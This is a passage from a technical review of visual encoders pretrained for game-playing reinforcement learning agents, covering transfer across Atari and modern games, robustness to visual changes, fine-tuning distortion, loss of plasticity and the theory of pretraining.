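Newer agents train on far larger collections. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 commercial games. Most gameplay videos don't record the player's inputs, so the researchers collected videos in which a picture of the controller in a corner of the screen lights up as the player presses buttons. A separate network reads the inputs from this picture, with 96% accuracy for the buttons, and the researchers hide the picture from the agent. NitroGen then learns by behaviour cloning. Its encoder is SigLIP 2, a general-purpose vision network, and a second network uses the features of a single frame to generate the next 16 actions.

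To test transfer, the researchers left one game out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the whole agent on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with the same architecture trained from scratch on the same data. They did this for two games and varied the amount of data.

| Unseen game | Tasks | Relative gain over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike seen from above at an angle | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
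| 3D action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Combat, with 30 hours of data | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Navigation, with 30 hours of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Mechanics specific to the game, with 30 hours of data | 5% |

These gains are relative, so an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from completing 25% of a task to completing 38%.

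The game with the larger gain is an action role-playing game, the most common genre in the dataset at 34.9% of the hours. Magne and colleagues say that the roguelike's mechanics and visual style are less common. The differences between tasks follow the same pattern, since combat and navigation occur in many games, while the last group of tasks depends on rules the agent could only learn from the new game. This resembles the near and far results on Atari, although here the familiar and unfamiliar parts belong to the same game.

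The link between genre and transfer is tentative because it rests on only two unseen games. NitroGen's benchmark has three tasks per game, so if these results use those tasks, each of the last three figures in the table may come from a single task.

The results also don't show whether the gains come from better vision or better control. The pretrained agent has already learned what players tend to do with a controller in a fight, which could help even if its image features were no better than the baseline's. Testing a version that kept the pretrained encoder but reset the action network would address this. Magne and colleagues also describe the baseline only as the same architecture trained from scratch, which doesn't say whether its encoder started with SigLIP 2's published weights. If it did, the gains show what gameplay video adds to an encoder that can already recognise many objects.

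Magne and colleagues mention another agent of this kind, Game-TARS, which was developed at about the same time as NitroGen and trained on 20,000 hours of data, including play recorded by paid contractors.

### What a larger collection of games changes

XTRA's second experiment varied the number of pretraining games. The full set was Carnival, Centipede, Phoenix, Pooyan, River Raid, Video Pinball, Wizard of Wor and Yars' Revenge. After pretraining, the agent played 100,000 steps in each of five other games. Both the pretraining set and the five targets include many shooting games, although Xu and colleagues call the pretraining set diverse. In the last two columns, a score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches human play.

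| Pretraining games | Assault | Battle Zone | Hero | Krull | Seaquest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,256 | 10,125 | 6,815 | 5,591 | 771 | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1,464 | 9,550 | 8,507 | 7,349 | 628 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1,677 | 9,581 | 9,655 | 7,376 | 656 | 1.74 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1,742 | 14,631 | 10,632 | 7,736 | 750 | 1.87 | 0.35 |

Pretraining on more games helped overall, though the mean score exaggerates the effect of the first two games added. They raised the mean by 0.42, but Krull alone accounts for about 0.33 of that. Assault and Hero improved with each addition. Battle Zone did not improve until the set grew to eight games, and pretraining never improved results in Seaquest. The standard EfficientZero agent, which has a smaller network, scored 1,100 in Seaquest, so the full method was a poor choice for that game.

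Venuto and colleagues compared training on 9 source games with training on 36, and tested transfer to the five games that Lee and colleagues had held out. Performance was generally better with 36 source games.

A larger collection may help largely because it is more likely to include something that resembles the new game. Training on four shooting games helped with another shooting game, while training on four maze games did not, so the number of games matters less if the collection already includes similar ones. NitroGen's dataset has more than 1,000 games, but 15 of them have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the total hours. Even a collection of this size may include few games similar to an unusual one. NitroGen did not vary the number of games, and its gains can't be compared with the 45% on Atari because the tasks, scores and amounts of data all differ.

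In the experiments with XTRA and ALPT, each extra game also added data, so the improvement could come from variety or from volume. Mandi and colleagues separated the two in Coinrun by pretraining agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, always for 100 million steps, and then fine-tuning them for 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. Agents that had trained on more levels adapted better, even though they had seen less of each one. Coinrun levels differ only in their colours and layouts, so this is evidence about near shifts. An equivalent test for different games would compare, for example, pretraining on 4 games with 10 million transitions each and on 40 games with 1 million each.

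## Encoders pretrained on images from outside the game

Researchers can also pretrain an encoder on photographs, captioned images or first-person video. Such images are far more plentiful than recorded play, and anyone can download the finished encoders. One of these is SigLIP 2, which NitroGen uses. The table describes four others, with the amounts of data listed in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024). The R3M-style loss comes from the original R3M method.

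| Encoder | Pretraining data | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | Match each image with its caption |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | Match a teacher network's output, without labels |
| R3M | 5 million frames of first-person video | Learn the order of frames and match video with descriptions |
| VC-1 | 5.6 million images from first-person video, robot tasks, indoor scenes and photographs | Fill in hidden parts of an image |

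### Why game screens are difficult

An Atari sprite is often tiny and has a single flat colour, so it lacks the texture and shading that help identify objects in photographs. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, 256 of them for a 224-by-224 image, and relates them to each other. If we stretch an Atari screen to that size, each patch covers about 10 by 13 original pixels, and a ball 2 pixels wide and 4 high fills only 6% of a patch.

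Photo encoders can also lose the position of an object. Some learn by matching two random crops of the same picture, which favours features that stay the same when an object moves or changes size. Such features help with recognising a dog, but a Breakout player needs to know exactly where the ball is. The early layers of a convolutional network still preserve the picture's spatial layout, so they may suit games better than the network's final summary of the picture.

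Most photo encoders also process one image at a time, so the layers after the encoder have to detect movement by comparing features from successive frames. This works only if the features change when the ball moves a few pixels.

### Photo encoders on Atari games

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, pretrained an 18-layer ResNet on about 130,000 photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their method, APE, uses a contrastive loss like CURL's, so the network has to match two altered copies of a photograph. APE divides the photographs among several recipes, which by default differ in how often they blur the picture. After each pass over the data, it gives a larger share to the recipes that the network finds hardest:

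$$p_i^{t+1}=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha(1-\text{Acc}_i^t)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\alpha(1-\text{Acc}_j^t)\big)}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of recipe *i*, Accᵢ is the network's matching accuracy on it in pass *t*, and α controls how strongly the shares respond to accuracy. With α at 1 and accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the shares for the next pass are 29%, 32% and 39%.

Zhang and colleagues then used the encoder in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. They froze the first three of the encoder's four blocks and trained the last one with the agent. On 16 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, APE averaged 828 points after a million steps, compared with 803 for ordinary DreamerV3. One task, spinning an object with a finger, accounts for nearly all of the difference. APE had a bigger advantage early in training. After 100,000 steps,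 it averaged 837 on three of the tasks, compared with 459 for DreamerV3.

Zhang and colleagues report APE's Atari results for only five games, which they attribute to the wide gap between photographs and Atari screens. APE matched or beat DreamerV3 in four of them but did slightly worse in Boxing, where a randomly initialised encoder adapted better than the ImageNet features. The researchers suggest that ImageNet training biases an encoder towards recognising a single object per picture, so the agent tends to overlook its opponent.

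This explanation is plausible for Boxing, where the boxers are too large for small sprites to be the problem. But the evidence is mainly heat maps, and freezing may also have contributed. APE's first three blocks are frozen and keep the features they learned from photographs, while DreamerV3's own encoder can adapt every layer to the boxers. An encoder pretrained on photographs with several labelled objects would test the explanation more directly.

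The emphasis on blur might also be unsuitable for some games. Blurring can erase a two-pixel ball, so an encoder trained to match blurred and sharp pictures may not learn to represent the ball. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They found that a 50-layer encoder performed worse than the 18-layer one on control tasks, and they suspect that its more abstract features are less suitable for precise movements.

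Piccoli and colleagues got much worse results from Swin, a vision transformer pretrained on photographs. They froze it and trained an agent on its features with PPO. Their own method, Weight Sharing Attention (WSA), combines four frozen networks that they had pretrained on frames from each game. One of these networks, for example, picks out moving objects. WSA converts each network's output to a vector *E*ᵢ of the same length, and a small shared network gives it a weight *w*ᵢ based on the current screen. The agent then receives the weighted sum

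$$\mathcal{R}=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j |w_j|}\,E_i$$

| Agent | Pong | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent trained from scratch | 20.5 | 2,146 | 404 |
| Frozen Swin | −21.0 | 654 | 8 |
| WSA with frozen networks pretrained on the game | 21.0 | 2,530 | 100 |
| Pretraining skipped, with these networks trained alongside the agent | −20.3 | 689 | 9 |

With Swin, the agent lost every point in Pong. Piccoli and colleagues think that Atari screens are so unlike Swin's training images that its features are vague and incoherent. But another agent, in the last row of the table, failed almost as badly without using any photographs. The researchers ran this comparison with default training settings, so Swin's failure may be partly due to a setup that was hard to train.

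Swin was more useful in a robot simulator. An agent that combined it with CLIP and R3M learned to push a cube to a target in about 90% of test episodes. The researchers did not test Swin alone there, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

### Modern games

Encoders pretrained on photographs do not necessarily work well on modern games, even though these games look more like photographs. *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (Schäfer, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared ten frozen encoders with encoders trained from scratch. All the agents learned by behaviour cloning from human play, and a recurrent network after the encoder carried information forward from earlier frames.

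In Minecraft, the agent had one minute to chop down a tree. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, it stood in one place and shot at approaching enemies. The table gives the best result of each type, so the two scores in a row may come from different networks. Augmentation means random alterations to the training images.

| Encoder type | Minecraft: success rate | Counter-Strike: kills per minute |
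|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without augmentation | 24% | 6.8 |
| From scratch, with augmentation | 20% | 17.4 |
| DINOv2 | 32% | 5.5 |
| CLIP | 19% | 6.0 |
| FocalNet, trained to classify photographs | 16% | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion's image encoder | 20% | 0.9 |

DINOv2 also did best in the third game, Minecraft Dungeons, which shows the player's character from above at an angle. Schäfer and colleagues call the encoder a strong starting point for visually complex games. But in Counter-Strike, the best encoder trained from scratch scored almost three times as high as any pretrained one. This was surprising because Counter-Strike had the most realistic graphics of the three games. The researchers suspect that the pretrained features miss important information because the enemies barely stand out from the grey background.

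Augmentation might also explain much of the gap. The pretrained encoders were apparently used without it, since the researchers computed the features once, before training the agent. Without augmentation, the best encoder trained from scratch scored 6.8 kills per minute, close to CLIP's 6.0, and its score varied widely between runs.

Pretrained encoders did not clearly need less recorded play than encoders trained from scratch, although Schäfer and colleagues had expected them to. When they cut the Minecraft recordings from 40 minutes to about four, the success rate of the largest DINOv2 encoder fell from 32% to 15%, and that of the best encoder trained from scratch fell from 24% to 10%. The success rate of a smaller encoder trained from scratch fell less, from 23% to 17%. They suggest that with so little data, learning what to do is a bigger obstacle than learning to interpret the images.

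The clearest benefit of freezing the encoders was faster training. Computing the features in advance cut the time for 2,500 training steps with the largest DINOv2 from 280 minutes to less than five.

### Changing the appearance after training

All of these comparisons tested agents on games that looked the same as in training. Pretrained features might matter more when a game's appearance changes after training, because photographs cover a much wider range of colours and lighting than one game does. Few game studies test this. Piccoli and colleagues recoloured Breakout after training, but their WSA networks had learned from the game's own frames. Across 25 colour combinations, WSA averaged 39 to 50 points, while an ordinary agent averaged 11 to 15.

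WSA had reached nearly 300 points in training, so it still lost most of its score. The exact colours made surprisingly little difference, and WSA scored about 45 points even with the nearly invisible black bricks. Some other difference between the training and test setups may therefore have contributed to the drop.

Most of the evidence on such changes comes from simulated robots and vehicles, and at first it seems contradictory. Schneider and colleagues tested frozen encoders in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that learn a model of their environment. The tasks included simple control, robot manipulation and collecting objects in 3D rooms. They varied properties such as the colours and sizes of objects during training, and held back about 20% of the variations for testing. Agents with an encoder trained from scratch generally learned at least as fast as agents with pretrained ones, and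 scored higher on average even on the held-back variations.

Encoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves also did worse, so the unfamiliar look of simulators can't fully explain the poor results. Schneider and colleagues point to the reward predictions that these agents use for planning. Agents that predicted rewards less accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state were only weakly correlated with scores (−0.22). Pretraining on photos doesn't use rewards, so it may discard details that matter for predicting them.

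Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, thought the test had been too easy. An agent trained on many colours can learn to ignore colour, so it has little difficulty with a few held-back ones. They therefore also changed things that had stayed constant during training, which they call a hard shift.

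Jones and colleagues compared DreamerV3's usual encoder, trained from scratch, with the pretrained encoders DINOv2 and CLIP on two tasks. They froze each pretrained encoder, trained only the last quarter of its layers, or trained all of it. In the first task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist picked up objects from a table. The easy test used new objects in new positions, and the hard test also replaced the light wooden tabletop with a darker one. In the second task, a car learned to drive on a motorway in mostly sunny weather and then faced fog, rain and finally darkness.

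The next table shows the percentage of its original score that each agent lost, with scores scaled so that random play is 0. A loss above 100% means the agent did worse than random play. The last column gives the pretrained encoder with the smallest loss.

| Change after training | Loss with the encoder from scratch | Smallest loss with a pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Darker tabletop, new objects and positions | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, last quarter trained) |
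| Cloud, fog and some rain | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Night-time fog, partly with heavy rain | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

This comparison is somewhat biased toward pretraining because it sets the best of six pretrained versions against a single baseline, with three training runs for each. The pretrained networks were also larger and received sharper images. But size and image quality can't fully explain the result, because the versions of DINOv2 and CLIP with every layer trained had the same advantages and still failed with the new tabletop and in the worst driving conditions. Training every layer apparently removed much of the original features' robustness.

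Jones and colleagues therefore disagree with Schneider and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. In the easy tabletop test, Jones and colleagues also found that pretrained encoders did worse than the one trained from scratch, and that the average loss across all the encoders was only 4.7%. They found no significant difference in learning speed either, even with full fine-tuning. Pretraining helped when the new appearance differed in a way the agent had never had to handle.

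The studies also differ in what the agent's model learned to reconstruct. With pretrained encoders, DreamerV3 reconstructed the encoder's features in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, but the image itself in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Reconstructing the image might help an agent keep useful detail, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the different conclusions, because the pretrained encoders still did worse in the easy test.

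Training only the last quarter of the layers was a good compromise. It gave the best score under the hardest shift in three of the four combinations of encoder and task. In the fourth, driving with DINOv2, the frozen version did better.

### What makes an encoder robust?

*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 pretrained models on ten tasks in two robot simulators. Encoders designed for manipulation and control did not reliably generalize to subtle changes in lighting and texture, or to scenes with distracting objects.

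Jones and colleagues report that this line of research found a better predictor in emergent segmentation. Some vision transformers outline objects in their attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that the network weights most heavily, although nobody trained them to do so. The Jaccard index measures how well such an outline *A* matches the object's true outline *B*:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

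If the two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 60, the index is 60/140, or 0.43. On ordinary photographs, frozen DINOv2 scored 0.42 and frozen CLIP scored 0.34.

In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the index correlated strongly with scores under the hardest shifts (0.80 for driving and 0.81 for the tabletop). Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs correlated even more strongly (0.92 and 0.86), although the earlier research had found it a poor predictor. This is probably because Jones and colleagues included fine-tuned encoders, so both measures partly reflect how much each encoder had forgotten. The comparison also covers only six cases (two encoders at three levels of fine-tuning), which is too few to tell which measure is better.

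### From simulated robots to games

The distinction between easy and hard shifts should carry over to games. An agent trained only on the default version of Breakout always sees the wall, so hiding it is a hard shift. Rusu and colleagues' default agent lost most of its score when the wall was hidden. Partial fine-tuning is also worth trying in games, because it lets an encoder adapt to sprites without losing everything it learned before.

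The size of the benefit and the ranking of encoders probably won't carry over. DINOv2's training data includes many photographs of objects and scenes like those in the robot and driving simulators, so it may segment a fork on a table far better than a falling bomb in Space Invaders. Even among games, it ranked first in Minecraft but well behind the best encoder in Counter-Strike. The robot and driving tests also didn't change the rules, so they can't be used to predict the effect of a rule change like Breakthru.

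In robotics, researchers usually want an encoder to ignore changes in colour and lighting, because a fork on a darker table is still a fork. In a game, such changes can affect what the player should do. An encoder that represents red and green tiles identically might be more robust to recolouring, but it would be useless for Klax, where the player has to match tiles by colour.

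## What transfer results say about robustness

Whether an encoder counts as robust depends on the test, because it can do well in one and badly in another. Researchers can test a trained agent on a changed game without further training, train it on the changed game first, or change the game again after that training.

### Three quantities

Let *J*(π, *G*) be the average score of agent π in game *G*, scaled so that random play gets 0. An agent π<sub>*G*</sub> has trained on game *G*, which then changes to *G*′. Retention is the share of its score that the agent keeps without further training:

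$$\text{Retention}=\frac{J(\pi_G,\,G')}{J(\pi_G,\,G)}$$

For the adapted score, we take a pretrained encoder φ and train an agent π<sub>φ,*n*</sub> on the changed game for *n* steps before testing it there:

$$\text{Adapted score}=J(\pi_{\varphi,n},\,G')$$

If the game then changes again, to *G*″, and the agent gets no more training, we can measure its retention after adaptation:

$$\text{Retention after adaptation}=\frac{J(\pi_{\varphi,n},\,G'')}{J(\pi_{\varphi,n},\,G')}$$

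The two retentions measure robustness, while the adapted score measures how good a starting point the encoder is. Retention is best reported with the score itself, because a weak agent's score has little room to fall.

In an invented example, all the enemies in a shooting game are dark. In the changed version, some are light and worth three times as many points. Encoder P produces the same features for light and dark enemies, while encoder Q distinguishes them. Later, the background also becomes lighter. A score of 1 means performance equal to that of a strong agent trained on the version being tested.

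| Encoder | Original game | Changed game, no training | Changed game, after 50,000 steps | Lighter background, no further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The agent with encoder P keeps shooting at everything and retains 75% of its score. The agent with Q retains only 25%, because its policy was never trained on the features of a light enemy. After training, Q has the higher adapted score, since its agent can learn to shoot the valuable enemies first. When the background changes, the agent with P retains 80% of its score and the agent with Q retains 40%. Someone who looked only at adapted scores would choose Q, even for a game that keeps changing.

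### What the main experiments measure

| Experiment | Change | Training between the change and the test | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, unchanged agents | Mode or difficulty | None | Retention |
| Rusu and colleagues, unchanged agents | Mode or difficulty | None | Retention |
| Rusu and colleagues, fine-tuned agents | Mode or difficulty | 10 million steps | Adapted score |
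| Kim and colleagues | New mode or new game | 50,000 frames or steps | Adapted score |
| Lee and colleagues | New game | 1% of the game's recordings | Adapted score |
| Xu and colleagues | New game | 100,000 steps | Adapted score |
| Magne and colleagues | New game | Up to 30 hours of recorded play or more | Adapted score |
| Jones and colleagues | New look, after training on the task | None | Retention after adaptation |

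Rusu and colleagues report unchanged agents' scores as percentages of a specialist's score on the new version. Retention as defined here divides by the agent's own earlier score instead, so these percentages are not quite retention.

In most pretrain-then-finetune benchmarks, the agent trains on the target game before the test, so the scores measure performance after adaptation. This is a sensible way to compare starting points, but descriptions of the results can suggest that the agent was tested without that training. Kim and colleagues, for example, write that task-specific knowledge showed limited "robustness" to changes of task, although every agent in their benchmark had trained on the new task.

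None of the game experiments in the table measures retention after adaptation. Piccoli and colleagues came close with recoloured Breakout, but they had pretrained their networks on Breakout itself, so the agent had not first adapted to a new game. Kim and colleagues trained clones on the default version of each game and could have measured retention with little extra work by running those clones on the altered modes.

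### A frozen encoder in a changed scene

The closest evidence comes from robotics. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) studied a three-jointed robot finger that had to reach for a cube or push it to a target. They pretrained 240 encoders on simulated pictures of the scene, with cubes in eight colours. Each encoder compressed a picture to ten numbers, and a second network learned to reconstruct the picture from them. They then froze the encoders and trained policies on their outputs, using cubes in only four of the colours.

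This design separates two kinds of unfamiliar colour. The other four training colours were new to the policy but not to the encoder, while further colours were new to both. Policies that scored well in training also tended to score well on colours new only to the policy. On colours new to both, the training score did not predict the test score.

Many policies still performed well. When a sphere replaced the cube in the reaching task, the finger covered an average of 95% of the possible distance to it if the policy had trained on that colour. With colours that were new to the encoder, the average was still above 80%. The researchers also ran 50 policies with promising encoders on the real robot, without further training. About 80% of them brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube.

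Träuble and colleagues looked for promising encoders by training a small network to read properties such as the cube's position from the features, then measuring its errors on pictures with an unfamiliar look. Encoders with smaller errors tended to produce agents that handled similar changes better. Game researchers could run the same test with the position of a ball or a bomb, which they can often find in the console's memory. This would take much less computation than training an agent for every encoder.

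The task made robustness easier to achieve, though, because the finger has to go to the same place whatever the object's colour, and the policy received the joint angles directly instead of relying on the encoder for them. The comparisons are also mainly between pretrained encoders, so they show that agents with frozen encoders can be robust, but not how much of that robustness comes from pretraining.

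### How full fine-tuning can distort good features

Freezing an encoder tests what it learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning on the new game can overwrite some of that. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen even when the pretrained features are excellent.

They analyse a simple network that predicts *v*ᵀ*Bx* from an input *x*, where the matrix *B* is the encoder and the vector *v* is the head. For a training example with the correct answer *y*, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

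$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top Bx-y)^2=2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top$$

The *x*ᵀ at the end means that training changes how the encoder responds to directions that occur in the training inputs, but not to directions at right angles to all of them. The head changes too, and it has to work with both the altered and the unaltered features.

Suppose the input has two parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct answer is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The pretrained encoder computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, so a head that multiplies this output by 2 would always give the correct answer. In the new training data, *x*₂ is always 0, perhaps because it represents an enemy that only appears in later versions of the game.

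If we freeze the encoder, the head learns to multiply by 2, which is correct for both parts. If we train everything with very small steps and the head starts at 0, the head and the encoder's weight on *x*₁ grow together. Training stops when their product is 2, with the head at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. The weight on *x*₂ is still 1, so the network computes 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. It makes no errors on the training data but gives the wrong output for the new enemy.

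A simple remedy is to train the head first with the encoder frozen, then train both together. In the example, the head would already be at 2 when the encoder is unfrozen, so the error would be zero and further training would change neither the head nor the encoder.

Kumar and colleagues tested these methods on image classification. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test images | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then everything |
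|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in fine-tuning (average of 6 datasets) | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| Different kind (average of 10 datasets) | 66.2 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings | 79.7 | 55.5 | 80.7 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on a close imitation of it | 82.7 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning therefore improved the adapted score but usually made the network worse at handling a further change. Stopping earlier did not solve this. Even when the researchers used the shifted images to choose the best stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen encoder.

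The evidence for the mechanism is more modest. On one dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001, which supports the remedy more clearly.

The argument also holds only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. It doesn't hold for the small shift in the last row of the table, and Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could also win when the pretrained encoder was weaker. Freezing is therefore less attractive for a game like Surround, where the pretrained features may fit badly.

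In experiments by Jones and colleagues, full fine-tuning also made photo encoders less robust, even though the encoder's learning rate was a tenth of that used for the rest of the agent. They suspect a different cause. When they fine-tuned all of CLIP, its attention spread to the table, so the agent may have learned to use details of the table's texture that disappeared when the texture changed.

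The remedy would be easy to apply to Kim and colleagues' video encoders. After training the neck and head as they do now, they could unfreeze the encoder and continue training, instead of restarting with a random head.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Reinforcement learning adds a problem that training on a fixed set of images doesn't have, because the agent's own play determines what it learns from. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes pretrained agents that can handle situations they don't reach early in fine-tuning. While the agent trains on the situations it does reach, it gets worse at the others, and it may have lost the pretrained skill by the time it reaches them.

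Standard methods for preserving earlier knowledge were tested in Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack, a long dungeon game. In NetHack, they helped the agent score over 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network in the same scenario. This score was measured after fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning can waste pretrained knowledge even when the game does not change again.

A network can also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In one, the network can no longer fit new training data. In the other, it fits the data but does worse on new inputs than it should.

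Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem on Atari. A Rainbow agent played five games in a fixed order, with 20 million frames per visit, and then started the cycle again. It usually did well on its first visit to a game. On later visits, it learned more slowly and typically ended with a lower score, until in some games it stopped improving. An agent that started from scratch on every visit would have done better. (The researchers did not run this second agent. They assumed that it would repeat the first visit's results each time.)

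The researchers then repeated the experiment with different modes of a single game. In Breakout, the agent again got worse, especially in modes where the player can steer or catch the ball. In Freeway, it recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in all but one mode. Similar games therefore seem to reduce the risk of getting worse but do not remove it. Because each experiment had only five runs, the researchers present the results as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

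Inside the network, fewer and fewer units were active. A standard unit outputs max(0, *x*), so when its input *x* is negative it outputs 0 and its incoming weights get no gradient. The weights changed less on each visit even though the agent's errors remained large. Abbas and colleagues found that it helped to replace each unit with a pair:

$$\text{CReLU}(x)=\big[\max(0,x),\ \max(0,-x)\big]$$

For an input of −3, the standard unit outputs 0 and the pair outputs 0 and 3, so the pair can still pass a learning signal.

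Inactive units are probably not the whole explanation. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several proposed causes and found that none could explain the problem alone. It found that a crucial factor is the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move.

Poor exploration can look like a loss of plasticity, because an agent that never finds the rewards also stops improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) rules out exploration as the cause by using a sequence of related prediction problems from the Atari game Up'n Down, in which the network does not choose its own data. The network's ability to learn declined over the sequence, even though practice on the earlier problems could have helped with the later ones.

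Remedies for plasticity loss do not carry over reliably either. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested them on agents that learn only from their current play. Several methods that had worked in other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy at all. A group of methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently, including in Montezuma's Revenge and Procgen.

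When Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned agents from the default game, transfer was positive in a majority of cases, so the results above do not show that a pretrained encoder is usually a bad starting point. A poor result after full fine-tuning also does not show that the pretrained features were poor, because fine-tuning may have overwritten them or the network may have become hard to train.

### What theory allows

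In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) ask how much pretraining could help in principle. In their setting, the training games and the test game come from the same probability distribution 𝔻, and the agent does not know which game it has been given.

An agent that has not practiced in the test game can fall short of the best score even with perfect pretraining. Suppose two games look identical, but one gives a point for moving left and the other gives a point for moving right. If the two are equally likely, any fixed policy averages half a point, while the best policy for each game scores a full point. No encoder can raise that average, because the screen does not show which game the agent is playing.

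If the agent can practise for *K* episodes, we can measure what it loses along the way. This is its regret:

$$\text{Reg}_K=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mathbb{D}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_M^{*}-V_M^{\pi_k}\right)\right]$$

Here *V*\*<sub>*M*</sub> is the best possible average score in game *M*, and the second term is the average score of the agent's policy in episode *k*. Regret therefore includes the score lost while learning as well as the final result.

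Ye and colleagues prove that there are sets of games where, as *K* grows without limit, knowing 𝔻 exactly reduces regret by at most a constant factor. The agent's prior knowledge stays the same while it keeps learning from the game. Their proof still allows a sixteenfold reduction, which would be very useful in practice, but they suspect that the true limit could be close to no reduction.

The result for a fixed number of episodes is more encouraging. Their algorithm uses pretraining to collect a small set of policies, along with the score that each one should achieve. In the test game, it tries the policy with the highest expected score and discards it if the actual score falls short. Its regret is at most of the order of

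$$\sqrt{C(\mathbb{D})\,K\log^2K}+C(\mathbb{D})$$

*C*(𝔻) is the smallest number of games that together make up more than 1 − 1/√*K* of the probability, where *K* is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, this threshold is 99%. If three versions of a game make up more than 99% of the probability, *C*(𝔻) is at most 3, even if thousands of other versions exist. Standard bounds without pretraining instead grow with the number of states and actions, which can be very large.

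The theory supports pretraining when practice is limited and the new game resembles the old ones. It has little direct bearing on encoders, since the algorithm transfers whole policies. It also doesn't cover a game like Surround if the training distribution contains no such games, a case Ye and colleagues leave open.

Their advice also differs from the usual call for more varied data. If an agent cannot practise in the target environment and mistakes would have serious consequences, they recommend finding a training environment close to the target instead of training on a diverse collection.

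### Three common claims

| Claim | Strongest reading the evidence supports | Test that would settle the broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Generalises across games" | A frozen encoder pretrained on many games helps an agent learn a new game from little data, compared with a frozen random encoder | Learning curves on many new games, with frozen, fine-tuned and from-scratch encoders |
| "Robust to visual change" | In some robot and driving simulations, frozen or partly fine-tuned photo encoders keep more of an agent's score when its surroundings change in a new way | Retention when only a game's appearance changes, for agents with similar scores beforehand |
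| "Task-agnostic features transfer better" | After cloning, video encoders had the highest average on five far games, but not on the near games | Pretraining on a gradual mix of objectives, with several runs per mix and many far games |

The best defence of "generalises across games" is that it is reasonable to let an agent practise in the new game. People need practice too, and the argument about left and right shows that no agent can always do without it. If the same frozen features help in shooting games, mazes and arithmetic puzzles, it seems fair to call them general.

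This is a good answer to the objection that the agents trained on the new games, but the baseline, a frozen random encoder, is still weak. Learning curves would show whether pretraining still helps after 50,000, 1 million and 10 million steps. If agents trained from scratch catch up quickly, the encoder saves training time but doesn't let agents do anything they couldn't learn without it.

The robot finger results are some evidence that pretrained encoders are robust to visual change. The encoders were trained only on simulated images with eight cube colours, yet many policies worked with a real camera. By this reasoning, an encoder trained on millions of varied photographs should be even more likely to recognise a repainted object.

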